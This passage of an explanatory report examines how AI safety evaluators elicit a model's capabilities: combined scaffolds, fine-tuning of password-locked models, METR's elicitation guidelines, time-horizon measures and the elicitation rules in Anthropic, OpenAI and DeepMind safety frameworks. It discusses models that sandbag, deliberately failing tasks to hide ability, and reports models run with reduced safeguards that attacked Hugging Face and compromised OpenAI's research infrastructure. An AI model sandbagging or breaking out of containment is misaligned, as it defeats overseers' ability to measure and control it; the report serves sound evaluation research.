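The other solution, expert best-of-N, lets a human expert guide the agent and then discounts the result for the help it received. It underestimated the solve rate on every task tested, and by more than the milestone method did. According to the analysis, the discount factor caused the error. For example, if an expert chooses among five proposed actions at each of ten steps and the evaluator divides by five each time, the estimate falls to about one in ten million, even when the agent would usually have chosen well without help.

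Both methods thus err toward underestimating the model's capability, which is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation. They can show that a rare success is possible, but a low estimate from either one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Do combined scaffolds go beyond the union?

An untested method may be a combination of tested ones. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. They also ran four of the scaffolds in parallel, first independently and then with a shared folder where the agents could post notes on their findings.

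| Set-up | Solved, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex CLI | 15 | $1,713 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Union of four scaffolds (all but Mistral Vibe) | 17 | $8,841 |
| The same four side by side, no shared notes | 17 | $7,322 |
| The same four with shared notes | 19 | $5,480 |

Mistral Vibe solved one challenge that the other four had missed, so the union of all five is 18. The team with shared notes solved 19, so it solved at least one challenge that none of the scaffolds had solved separately. Taken at face value, the oracle union was below what the same model and scaffolds could do together.

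The difference is too small to be strong evidence. Even if the agents with shared notes solved everything the separate agents did plus two more challenges, both extra successes would go to the agents with shared notes one time in four if each were equally likely to go to either group. Two runs of the same system could also differ by this much. If the system had a 50% chance of solving each of four challenges in each run, and its other results stayed the same, the second run would beat the first by two or more about one time in seven.

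In experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams with a shared forum beat separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks. This makes a real benefit more plausible but doesn't show how large it would be here.

Of the 17 solved challenges, GCAI solved two that no other scaffold did, so the other three scaffolds solved 15 between them. Claude Code and Codex CLI each solved 15, so they must have solved the same ones. The union's entire lead over the best single scaffold therefore came from GCAI. A language model had repeatedly rewritten that scaffold, keeping each new version only if it scored higher on Cybench tasks. If any of the 33 challenges were among those tasks, some of the lead may come from tuning the scaffold on the test challenges.

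Cost is another reason for caution. Claude Code and Codex CLI solved the same challenges, but Codex CLI cost a third as much. Three runs of Codex CLI would cost $5,139, slightly less than the team with shared notes, so the fairest comparison with that team would be Codex CLI's pass@3.

An evaluator can allow for untried methods by looking at what others have achieved with similar models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. For each amount of computing power used in initial training, it estimates the accuracy that 98 percent of post-trained models do not exceed. If a model scores far below this boundary, its developer has reason to suspect that better post-training would bring out more capability. But the boundary reflects only existing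 techniques, and for mathematical reasoning it kept rising over time.

### Does fine-tuning reveal hidden abilities?

Prompts and scaffolds don't change the model's parameters, so combining their results can miss capabilities that a little training would bring out. This matters most when users can train the model themselves because the developer has released the parameters or offers fine-tuning as a service.

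Researchers can only measure how well fine-tuning finds hidden abilities if they already know what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password.

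In many cases, very little training was enough to restore the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each short answer contains little information. Training on examples from one easily recognised group of problems also restored performance on other groups. Training on one task could unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

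The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on answers from a weaker one, Llama 7B, the trained model did better than Llama 7B but never reached its own full performance. On a task that required explaining mistakes in code, the model fell far short of its full performance even with good examples, probably because it could not imitate them well.

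Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers but no examples of good ones. It also recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the model's initial attempts were reasonable. If the model almost never produces a good answer, training has almost nothing to reward.

The researchers had deliberately installed the hidden abilities in these small models, and an ability that a model fails to show for other reasons may be harder to recover. A later study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, avoids this limitation by using ordinary models. It measures how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning is possible when only a few parameters can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent.

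At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text. Hardly any new skill would fit in that space, so the model must already have had most of what it needed, though some of the improvement may just be learning the expected form of the answer. The study suggests that the number of parameters needed could help distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching one.

These results make a modest fine-tuning run worth adding to the union of methods, but the new total is still not an upper bound on what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't measure what tools or scaffolds would add. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has tried might reveal it.

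### What if the model withholds effort?

Every estimate based on extra runs assumes that the model's failures are genuine. A sandbagging model may fail the same tasks every time, which produces the same data as a model that lacks the ability. In that case, pass@k levels off, no task has just one success, and the Chao2 estimate of how many more tasks the model could solve is zero.

Password-locked models are a simplified version of this situation, and results on them are encouraging when evaluators have good examples to train the model on. Elicitation is hardest for abilities that exceed those of any human demonstrator, where evaluators may have no good examples to give. Reinforcement learning then works only if evaluators can recognise a good answer and the model sometimes produces one.

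## What do frontier safety frameworks require about elicitation?

A frontier safety framework links safeguards to capability thresholds, descriptions of dangerous things a model might do or help someone do. Developers can rarely test for these directly, since they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. They use substitute tests, such as laboratory questions or simulated cyberattacks, and choose in advance a warning score at which the model may have reached the threshold. If the model scores below it, the developer can proceed with existing safeguards. Otherwise, the developer investigates further or strengthens the safeguards.

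The elicitation gap matters most when the score is low. Such a result is reassuring only if

measured score + elicitation gap + later improvement < warning score

where the later improvement is whatever better methods will add before the developer tests again. Suppose the warning score is 60 percent and the model scores 45. If a skilled user could already get 10 points more, the model is still below the line at 55. If new scaffolds then add 8 points, users can reach 63 percent while the developer is still relying on the result of 45. A score that is too high is easier to catch, because it leads to more testing, while a low one often ends the matter.

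METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a feature that company policies share, meaning that developers intend not to underestimate what a model can do. This does not guard against overestimates. A developer could satisfy it by reporting the oracle union without removing successes that came from lucky guesses or grading errors.

### What the thresholds already specify

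A capability ceiling depends on a user, a class of methods and a budget, and some thresholds specify one or more of these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a High threshold, and even during development for one that reaches a Critical threshold. In biology, the High threshold is about helping novices create known threats, while the Critical threshold includes helping experts develop new ones. Testers who get little out of a model by asking novice questions have therefore learned little about whether it reaches the Critical threshold.

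OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Tests that use prompts alone can't rule out that a model meets this threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet it, given "the right tools and access". OpenAI had earlier thought that Astra might meet the threshold, and concluded that it did after running more evaluations.

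Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is specific about users and, in one case, cost. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model can meet the threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A model that needed twenty agent loops on every task to do this might fail the cost condition, even if a very high share of tasks had at least one successful run.

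The thresholds don't determine how hard testers must look for the best method, and here the texts differ much more.

### Five questions about each text

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the most detailed rules on elicitation, but Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, from July, as current. In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

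| | Anthropic, 2025 (replaced) | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods to try | Basic fine-tuning at least; consider scaffolding and expert prompting | None named | None named |
| Skill and budget to match | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers | No rule for testers | No rule for testers |
| Test without safeguards? | Yes | No rule | No rule |
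| Margin for later improvements | Headroom of no fixed size, plus informal forecasts | No rule | "Appropriate safety margins" of no fixed size |
| What prompts new work | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better methods | A report every 3 to 6 months, and extra analysis for much more capable models | An updated model, or reason to think its risk has changed |

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that researchers could not get useful enough results from the model. At minimum, the researchers would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to test it without the safety training that might hide an ability, on the assumption that attackers could bypass that training or steal the model. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

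Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set numerical targets, such as using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling or step-by-step reasoning. It had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. Anthropic considered the risk of serious under-elicitation low.

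An outsider can check whether a company used 1 percent of its compute on elicitation, but the choice of 1 percent is hard to justify. Requiring a company to match a realistic attacker's elicitation is easier to justify but harder to check, because someone has to decide who the attacker is and what they can do.

The 2026 policy relies even more on judgement. Anthropic writes that it can't specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports with its evaluation results and reasoning. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and they assess the rigour of the analysis. They could therefore criticise Anthropic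 for trying too few elicitation methods, but the company would not have broken a rule about which methods to try.

OpenAI comes closest to addressing the difference between a measured score and a ceiling. Its Frontier Governance Framework treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling," on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI also reports having treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is an example of past caution, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to the same response. Calling a score a lower bound also does not show how far above it the ceiling might be.

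OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for an upper bound only in its plans for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The framework does not give a formula for this bound.

OpenAI is replacing this framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began the rewrite after Astra came close to the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

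OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Reducing safeguards makes the measurement more accurate but the test more dangerous, so containment has to be strong enough for the model's unknown capability ceiling, not just for its previous score.

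Google DeepMind addresses misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that testers build a set of tasks representing a dangerous capability and see whether they can use the model to score highly on it. Each threshold corresponds to a measurable score, and forecasts of when a model will reach it give the company time to prepare safeguards. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", bodies such as Google DeepMind's safety councils review and approve the response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies. An alert threshold can provide a safety margin if the developer sets it well below the level it considers dangerous.

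### Which estimate does each wording imply?

Neither version of Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a rule for combining the results of methods that solve different tasks. The wordings of these and the other texts point towards different estimates of a model's capability ceiling.

In the two-task example from the first section, the developer had promised extra safeguards at a score of 0.60. The best single method scored 0.55, a perfect router 0.75 and the oracle union 0.795, so the choice of measure determines whether the safeguards are required.

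| Wording, in brief | Estimate it suggests | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What a realistic attacker could get (Anthropic, 2025) | Depends on whether the attacker can tell which attempt worked | 0.55 to 0.795 |
| The "full extent" of capabilities (OpenAI, Preparedness Framework) | The union, or something higher | 0.795 or more |
| One-time elicitation is a lower bound (OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework) | Any measured score plus a margin | Above whichever score was measured |
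| Whether testers can score highly (Shah and colleagues) | Best single method, if testers use one throughout | 0.55 |
| Do not underestimate capabilities (METR) | The union | 0.795 |

Two developers could run the same tests on the same model, follow the wording of their own frameworks in good faith, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model needs safeguards.

The attacker-based wording is the most useful of these because a developer can turn it into a measurement. The developer would have to describe the attacker's budget, skill and means of checking an answer, then work out what score those resources allow. "Full extent" is simpler, but it has no natural stopping point, since more runs or methods might always solve another task.

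Some threshold definitions allow results from different elicitation methods to be combined. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold concerns exploits in many well-protected systems, and it doesn't require a single method to find them all. If one scaffold breaks into web browsers and another into operating systems, an attacker with both can attack both kinds of target. The attacker can usually tell which exploit worked, so the union of the tasks each method solves is a reasonable estimate for this threshold, as long as failed attempts don't alert the target.

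A threshold based on whether a model helps novices is harder to apply. If one prompt produces good advice on obtaining materials and another produces good advice on handling them, a novice who can't recognise good advice may not get both. Running the methods on separate question sets and pooling the correct answers would therefore overstate the help. A trial with novices would measure it more directly.

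The warning score must also be estimated in the same way as the model's score. If human experts solve 60 percent of a test's tasks with one attempt each, a developer might reasonably choose 60 percent as the warning score for expert-level ability. But a model that reaches 60 percent only in the union of ten runs has not matched the experts, who might also have solved more with ten attempts. OpenAI fixes its performance levels in advance, which prevents it from changing them after seeing a result. Fixing the number of runs and the way of combining them in advance would be just as useful.

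### Should testers match an attacker or outdo one?

Shah and colleagues start from an argument they call naive: if the developer's own staff can't cause a harmless stand-in for the harm, outsiders presumably can't cause the real harm. One problem they see is that an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did.

One response is to have testers put more effort into elicitation than any likely attacker would, but this can be far too cautious. GPT-5 solved 35 percent of the FrontierMath problems in Epoch AI's study within two runs and 46 percent within 32. Suppose those had been dangerous tasks with a warning score of 40 percent, and a realistic attacker could make only two attempts at each. Testing with 32 attempts would then lead to safeguards against a performance the attacker couldn't achieve, and legitimate users would face refused requests and delayed access.

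There is no agreed way to decide how much elicitation effort is enough. Shah and colleagues note that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. When they test safeguards, they give the red team advantages to make up for its limited time. For example, the team might know exactly how the safeguards work, or attack a version with looser settings. This takes less effort than matching an attacker's hours, but nobody knows how many hours of work such an advantage replaces.

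Zvi Mowshowitz makes the opposing case in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He argues that nobody can elicit a model's full capabilities the way the public will after release, so developers should set their thresholds on the assumption that others will elicit more than they did. He was writing about OpenAI's original framework, but the argument applies to any widely available model.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose 500 people look for a better method than the testers found, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. Testers who match the skill of a typical attacker can therefore still miss a method that one of the 500 finds, and once that person publishes it, anyone can use it.

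Both arguments can be right because they concern different times. Matching the attacker is a sensible way to measure what one person could do on the day of the test, and inflating that figure makes it harder to interpret. The margin covers what many people may discover later. It should be larger if the model has many users or if the developer can't withdraw it. A small margin may be enough for a model that only a few vetted organisations can use.

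Anthropic's 2025 policy made roughly this distinction. Testers had to match realistic attackers, and the headroom was for later changes, in case someone fine-tuned the model through Anthropic's own service or stole it in the following months. The headroom covered only techniques available to a moderately resourced group and excluded "surprising advances". Anthropic added that estimating these future effects was very difficult.

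A developer can also get a margin by testing for something easier than the dangerous ability. Under the same policy, Anthropic could rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails at these tasks is unlikely to replace a researcher, even if its testers missed a better scaffold. But this margin disappears when models pass the easier test.

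In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of these thresholds, which concerned automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it took a precaution without waiting for a clear test result.

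### When does a result expire?

A safety margin has to be large enough to last until the next test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new comprehensive assessment when a model's performance on relevant tests had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Effective compute expresses an improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Anthropic tracked elicitation methods by elapsed time because it had no way to measure how much they had improved.

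How quickly the first condition is met depends on the pace of progress. For illustration, Anthropic's 2026 policy uses a ninefold annual increase in effective compute as normal progress and an 81-fold annual increase as double that pace.

| Effective compute per year | Time to grow fourfold | Growth in six months | Would a sixfold buffer last six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 3-fold | Yes |
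| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 9-fold | No |

The six-month limit is reached first at the normal pace, but at double the pace the compute condition is reached first, and the original policy's buffer would run out before six months had passed. These calculations apply to a developer that keeps training new models. They do not measure how much a better scaffold adds to a model that is already public, which is why the policy needed the second condition.

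The 2026 policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules mainly concern publication, and they don't require Anthropic to repeat elicitation on an old model when someone outside the company finds a better way to use it.

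OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap. For its most capable models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on the model. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is considered similarly safe or safer under the EU code. But users' scaffolds may improve a great deal while the model itself stays the same, and OpenAI would have to test the model again to find out whether its capabilities had changed. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations if it has reason to believe that a model's risk has changed. A widely used new scaffold could count as a reason, though OpenAI does not mention one as an example.

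A more direct rule would be to retest whenever a public method beats the developer's own best score on a shared benchmark by a stated margin, without waiting for a scheduled date or a new model. This would work only for skills with public benchmarks, and the margin would have to be large enough that luck and tuning on the test tasks didn't constantly trigger retests.

### How independent assessors scored the frameworks

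Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, companies should set thresholds with safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They should also update their safeguards when outside conditions change, such as when scaffolding improves. This may be necessary even if the model stays the same.

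The overall scores were low, from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent.

| Dimension | Median | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk analysis and evaluation includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds. Risk treatment includes monitoring models and comparing the results with those thresholds. Even a company that copied the best available practice on every criterion of risk analysis would have scored only 39 percent. Improving elicitation rules therefore requires more than the weaker companies catching up with the leaders.

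The right-hand column is a kind of oracle result. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company received on each criterion, just as an evaluator might take the best method on each task. Across all criteria, this gives 54 percent, well above any single company's overall score. Because scoring involves judgement, the winner's curse may make this figure somewhat too high.

The assessment measures whether a company has written down a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A developer that tests many methods but publishes no rule about them could score poorly. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so Anthropic's top score applies to the older version, which had more detailed requirements on elicitation.

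Vague wording also has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. OpenAI's framework under this law is its Frontier Governance Framework. A regulator could fairly easily show that a company had skipped a promised fine-tuning run, but would find it much harder to show that the company had failed to treat a score as a lower bound. Companies may therefore have a reason to avoid precise promises about elicitation, even if they do the work.

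Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models by signing the code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's risk management criteria. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in the EU, California and New York. Gaps in the voluntary frameworks can therefore carry over into the law, but regulators can also fill them.

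### What changes when developers rely on safety cases?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't do the dangerous thing, and a red-teamed case is an argument that the safeguards hold even though it can. The elicitation gap can defeat an inability case, because a single untried method that succeeds would show that the model can do it.

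In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the abilities that emerge at each new level are hard to predict. OpenAI groups its first guidelines into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, and none of these is about proving that a model lacks an ability.

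OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has the same emphasis. It describes containing models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release. Each change of stage is a natural point to repeat elicitation, because it changes who can use the model and how many methods they will try.

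This approach makes sense for a model like Astra, which OpenAI already places at its highest cyber threshold, because scoring another ten points on a hacking benchmark would not change that classification. But the developer still needs to know what the model can do at its best, because the containment has to withstand it. A sandbox that contains a model running in a simple agent loop may not contain the same model with better tools, or a team of agents that share what they find.

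Elicitation is also part of testing safeguards. Suppose a red team finds ten ways to bypass a filter, and each works on a different 5 percent of harmful requests. An attacker who can try all ten on each request will succeed on half of them, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and blocks the account first. A safety case that reports only the best attack's success rate, 5 percent in this example, therefore needs separate evidence that monitoring would stop an attacker from trying the other nine.

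## What do developers and evaluators do in practice?

METR (2024) wrote guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities on agent tasks. The aim is a score that reflects what someone could get from the model with a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all that work. METR has three reasons for not testing the model exactly as it is. People may fine-tune it, for example after stealing its parameters. Users of a widely available model will try approaches that the testers did not. And a developer could adjust a model to fail the evaluation's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide when testers try to elicit it.

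The evaluator needs a development suite, which is a set of tasks for improving the method, and a separate test suite for the final score. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and give it the best available scaffold. At minimum, the model needs step-by-step reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks within its context window.
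2. Run it on the development suite, read the failures and sort them by how easily someone could fix them.
3. Fix the most important causes and run it again. Stop once the easy failures are gone and either every major type of failure has had attention, or the top five have and new types keep appearing.
4. Run it on the test suite and read every run that fell short of full marks. Correct only the failures that count as easy to fix.
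5. Look for signs of overfitting, gaming or faulty tasks, and write a report.

If the evaluator has several versions of the model or scaffold, METR recommends using the one that performs best. The starting point is therefore the set of tasks solved by the best single method, not the set solved by at least one method.

In its summary of the guidelines, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

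### Which failures count against the model?

Much depends on how the evaluator sorts the failures, and METR uses three categories:

| Type of failure | Example | What to do on the test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
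| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development suite and accept what remains |

A failure is spurious if it has little to do with ability and one fix would work on nearly all tasks. METR's test for bad habits is whether an attentive person without subject expertise could spot and correct them. The same mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model has a spurious problem if it always underestimates its task's difficulty, but the problem is real if the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens it will need.

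METR allows evaluators either to fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task or to count the failure as a success, and the choice can change the score considerably. Suppose that of 100 test runs, 50 succeed, 20 fail for spurious reasons and 30 fail for real ones. The raw score is 50 percent. If the evaluator reruns the 20 spurious failures and they succeed as often as the other 80 runs did, the score is 62.5 percent. If the evaluator counts them as successes, it is 70 percent.

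A corrected score can exceed the oracle union of the recorded runs, because it may credit the model with tasks it never completed. METR acknowledges that the procedure will overestimate a model if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. It will underestimate the model if they treat spurious failures as real, or if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure.

Different methods are most likely to solve different tasks when a behaviour involves a tradeoff. For example, careful checking may help the model solve one task but use up the budget on another, so no single setting does best on both. An evaluator who doesn't count failures from such tradeoffs against the model assumes that a user would pick the right behaviour for each task, which moves the estimate toward the score of a perfect router.

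Even "real" failures don't prove that the model lacks an ability. METR counts a failure as "real" if a better scaffold would help but would take a lot of work to design, and in those cases the final score is too low.

Most of METR's checks guard against underestimates. Evaluators can choose which runs to exclude or repeat, but not to lower the total score, and METR regards a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. Evaluators need specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, before they exclude a task with a high score. Other checks can reveal inflated scores. For example, if a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task, the task may be ambiguous, the agent may be crashing, or the high scores may be lucky guesses.

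At the end, the researchers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR would ideally test these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents actually achieve.

### A margin for better methods

Alongside the guidelines, METR published a study of how much post-training enhancements, such as better scaffolds and fine-tuning, improve an agent. METR said the study could inform the "safety margin" an evaluator adds for later improvements.

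METR used new tasks for this study so that scaffolds tuned on its main suite would not have an advantage. It listed two weaknesses that affect the margin in opposite directions. The tasks' difficulty may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would make enhancements look more effective than they are. A team with access to the model's parameters could also probably improve agents much more than METR had.

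The first weakness applies to margins in percentage points generally. Suppose a better scaffold multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.7 on every task. The model's score would rise from 50 to 73 percent on one set of tasks, but only from 5 to about 12 percent on a harder set. A margin measured on one set of tasks may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it tried to put an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months. It based this estimate on experience with earlier systems and the trend in time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time).

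This margin depends on which trend the evaluator uses. In an update to its task suite, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Over six months, a 4-hour horizon would grow to about 8 hours at the slowest rate and 17 hours at the fastest.

The trend behind a forecast like this combines better models with better ways of using them, so the forecast suits a developer who wants to know what its next models may do. It doesn't isolate how much more users could get from a model that is already public, which the 2024 margin was meant to estimate.

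### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

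A small change in success rate can look large when it is converted to a time horizon in hours. Suppose b is 1, so that doubling a task's length halves the model's odds of success. If a better scaffold raises the success rate on tasks at the model's horizon from 50 to 60 percent, and improves the odds by the same factor on all other tasks, the horizon grows by half.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first try the model on a small development set, where they choose among scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six independent times on each task in a larger test set. Choosing the scaffold on separate tasks prevents the winner's curse from inflating the final score.

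After the runs, automatic checks and human reviewers look for cheating, and the researchers check whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because tasks and software break and researchers have to restart runs.

A model's time horizon is based on its average success rate, so it doesn't give full credit for tasks the model solves only some of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore solved about two-thirds of the tasks at least once, but its average success rate would be about 50 percent if it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks. A user with a reliable way to check answers could get closer to two-thirds through repeated attempts.

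METR's time horizon is a lower bound with respect to elicitation, because an untried scaffold might do better and a worse one can be ignored. Other errors can still make the number of hours too high. METR thinks its estimates of human working time are probably too long, since the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. In the January 2026 suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had measured rather than estimated human times.

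The choice of tasks adds even more uncertainty. METR (2026) noted in a March analysis of its modelling assumptions that the suite had only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and that this alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results for public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgement rather than a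 checkable answer.

### How much do better scaffolds help?

Better elicitation can raise a model's score a lot. In 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with basic elicitation and 62.2 percent with much stronger elicitation. An evaluator who tested only the basic set-up would have underestimated the score the model could reach by almost half.

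METR (2026) compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with those from its usual general-purpose scaffolds, and found almost no gain from the companies' own agents. METR ran the comparison because some readers suspected that its scaffolds were underestimating models, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI had put into their coding agents.

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7 percent of random resamples of the data, practically a tie. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent of resamples. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct because the model proposes several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best. Neither difference was statistically significant.

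METR checked several other explanations. When it gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, the horizon barely changed. It also found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. METR still thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve the results moderately.

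Judging from the transcripts, a more polished product might not score higher because companies build Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check the work as it progresses, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

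METR had also been changing the software that runs its evaluations, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. These are the time horizons, in minutes, that it measured with each:

| Model | Vivaria, old tasks | Inspect, old tasks | Vivaria, new tasks | Inspect, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
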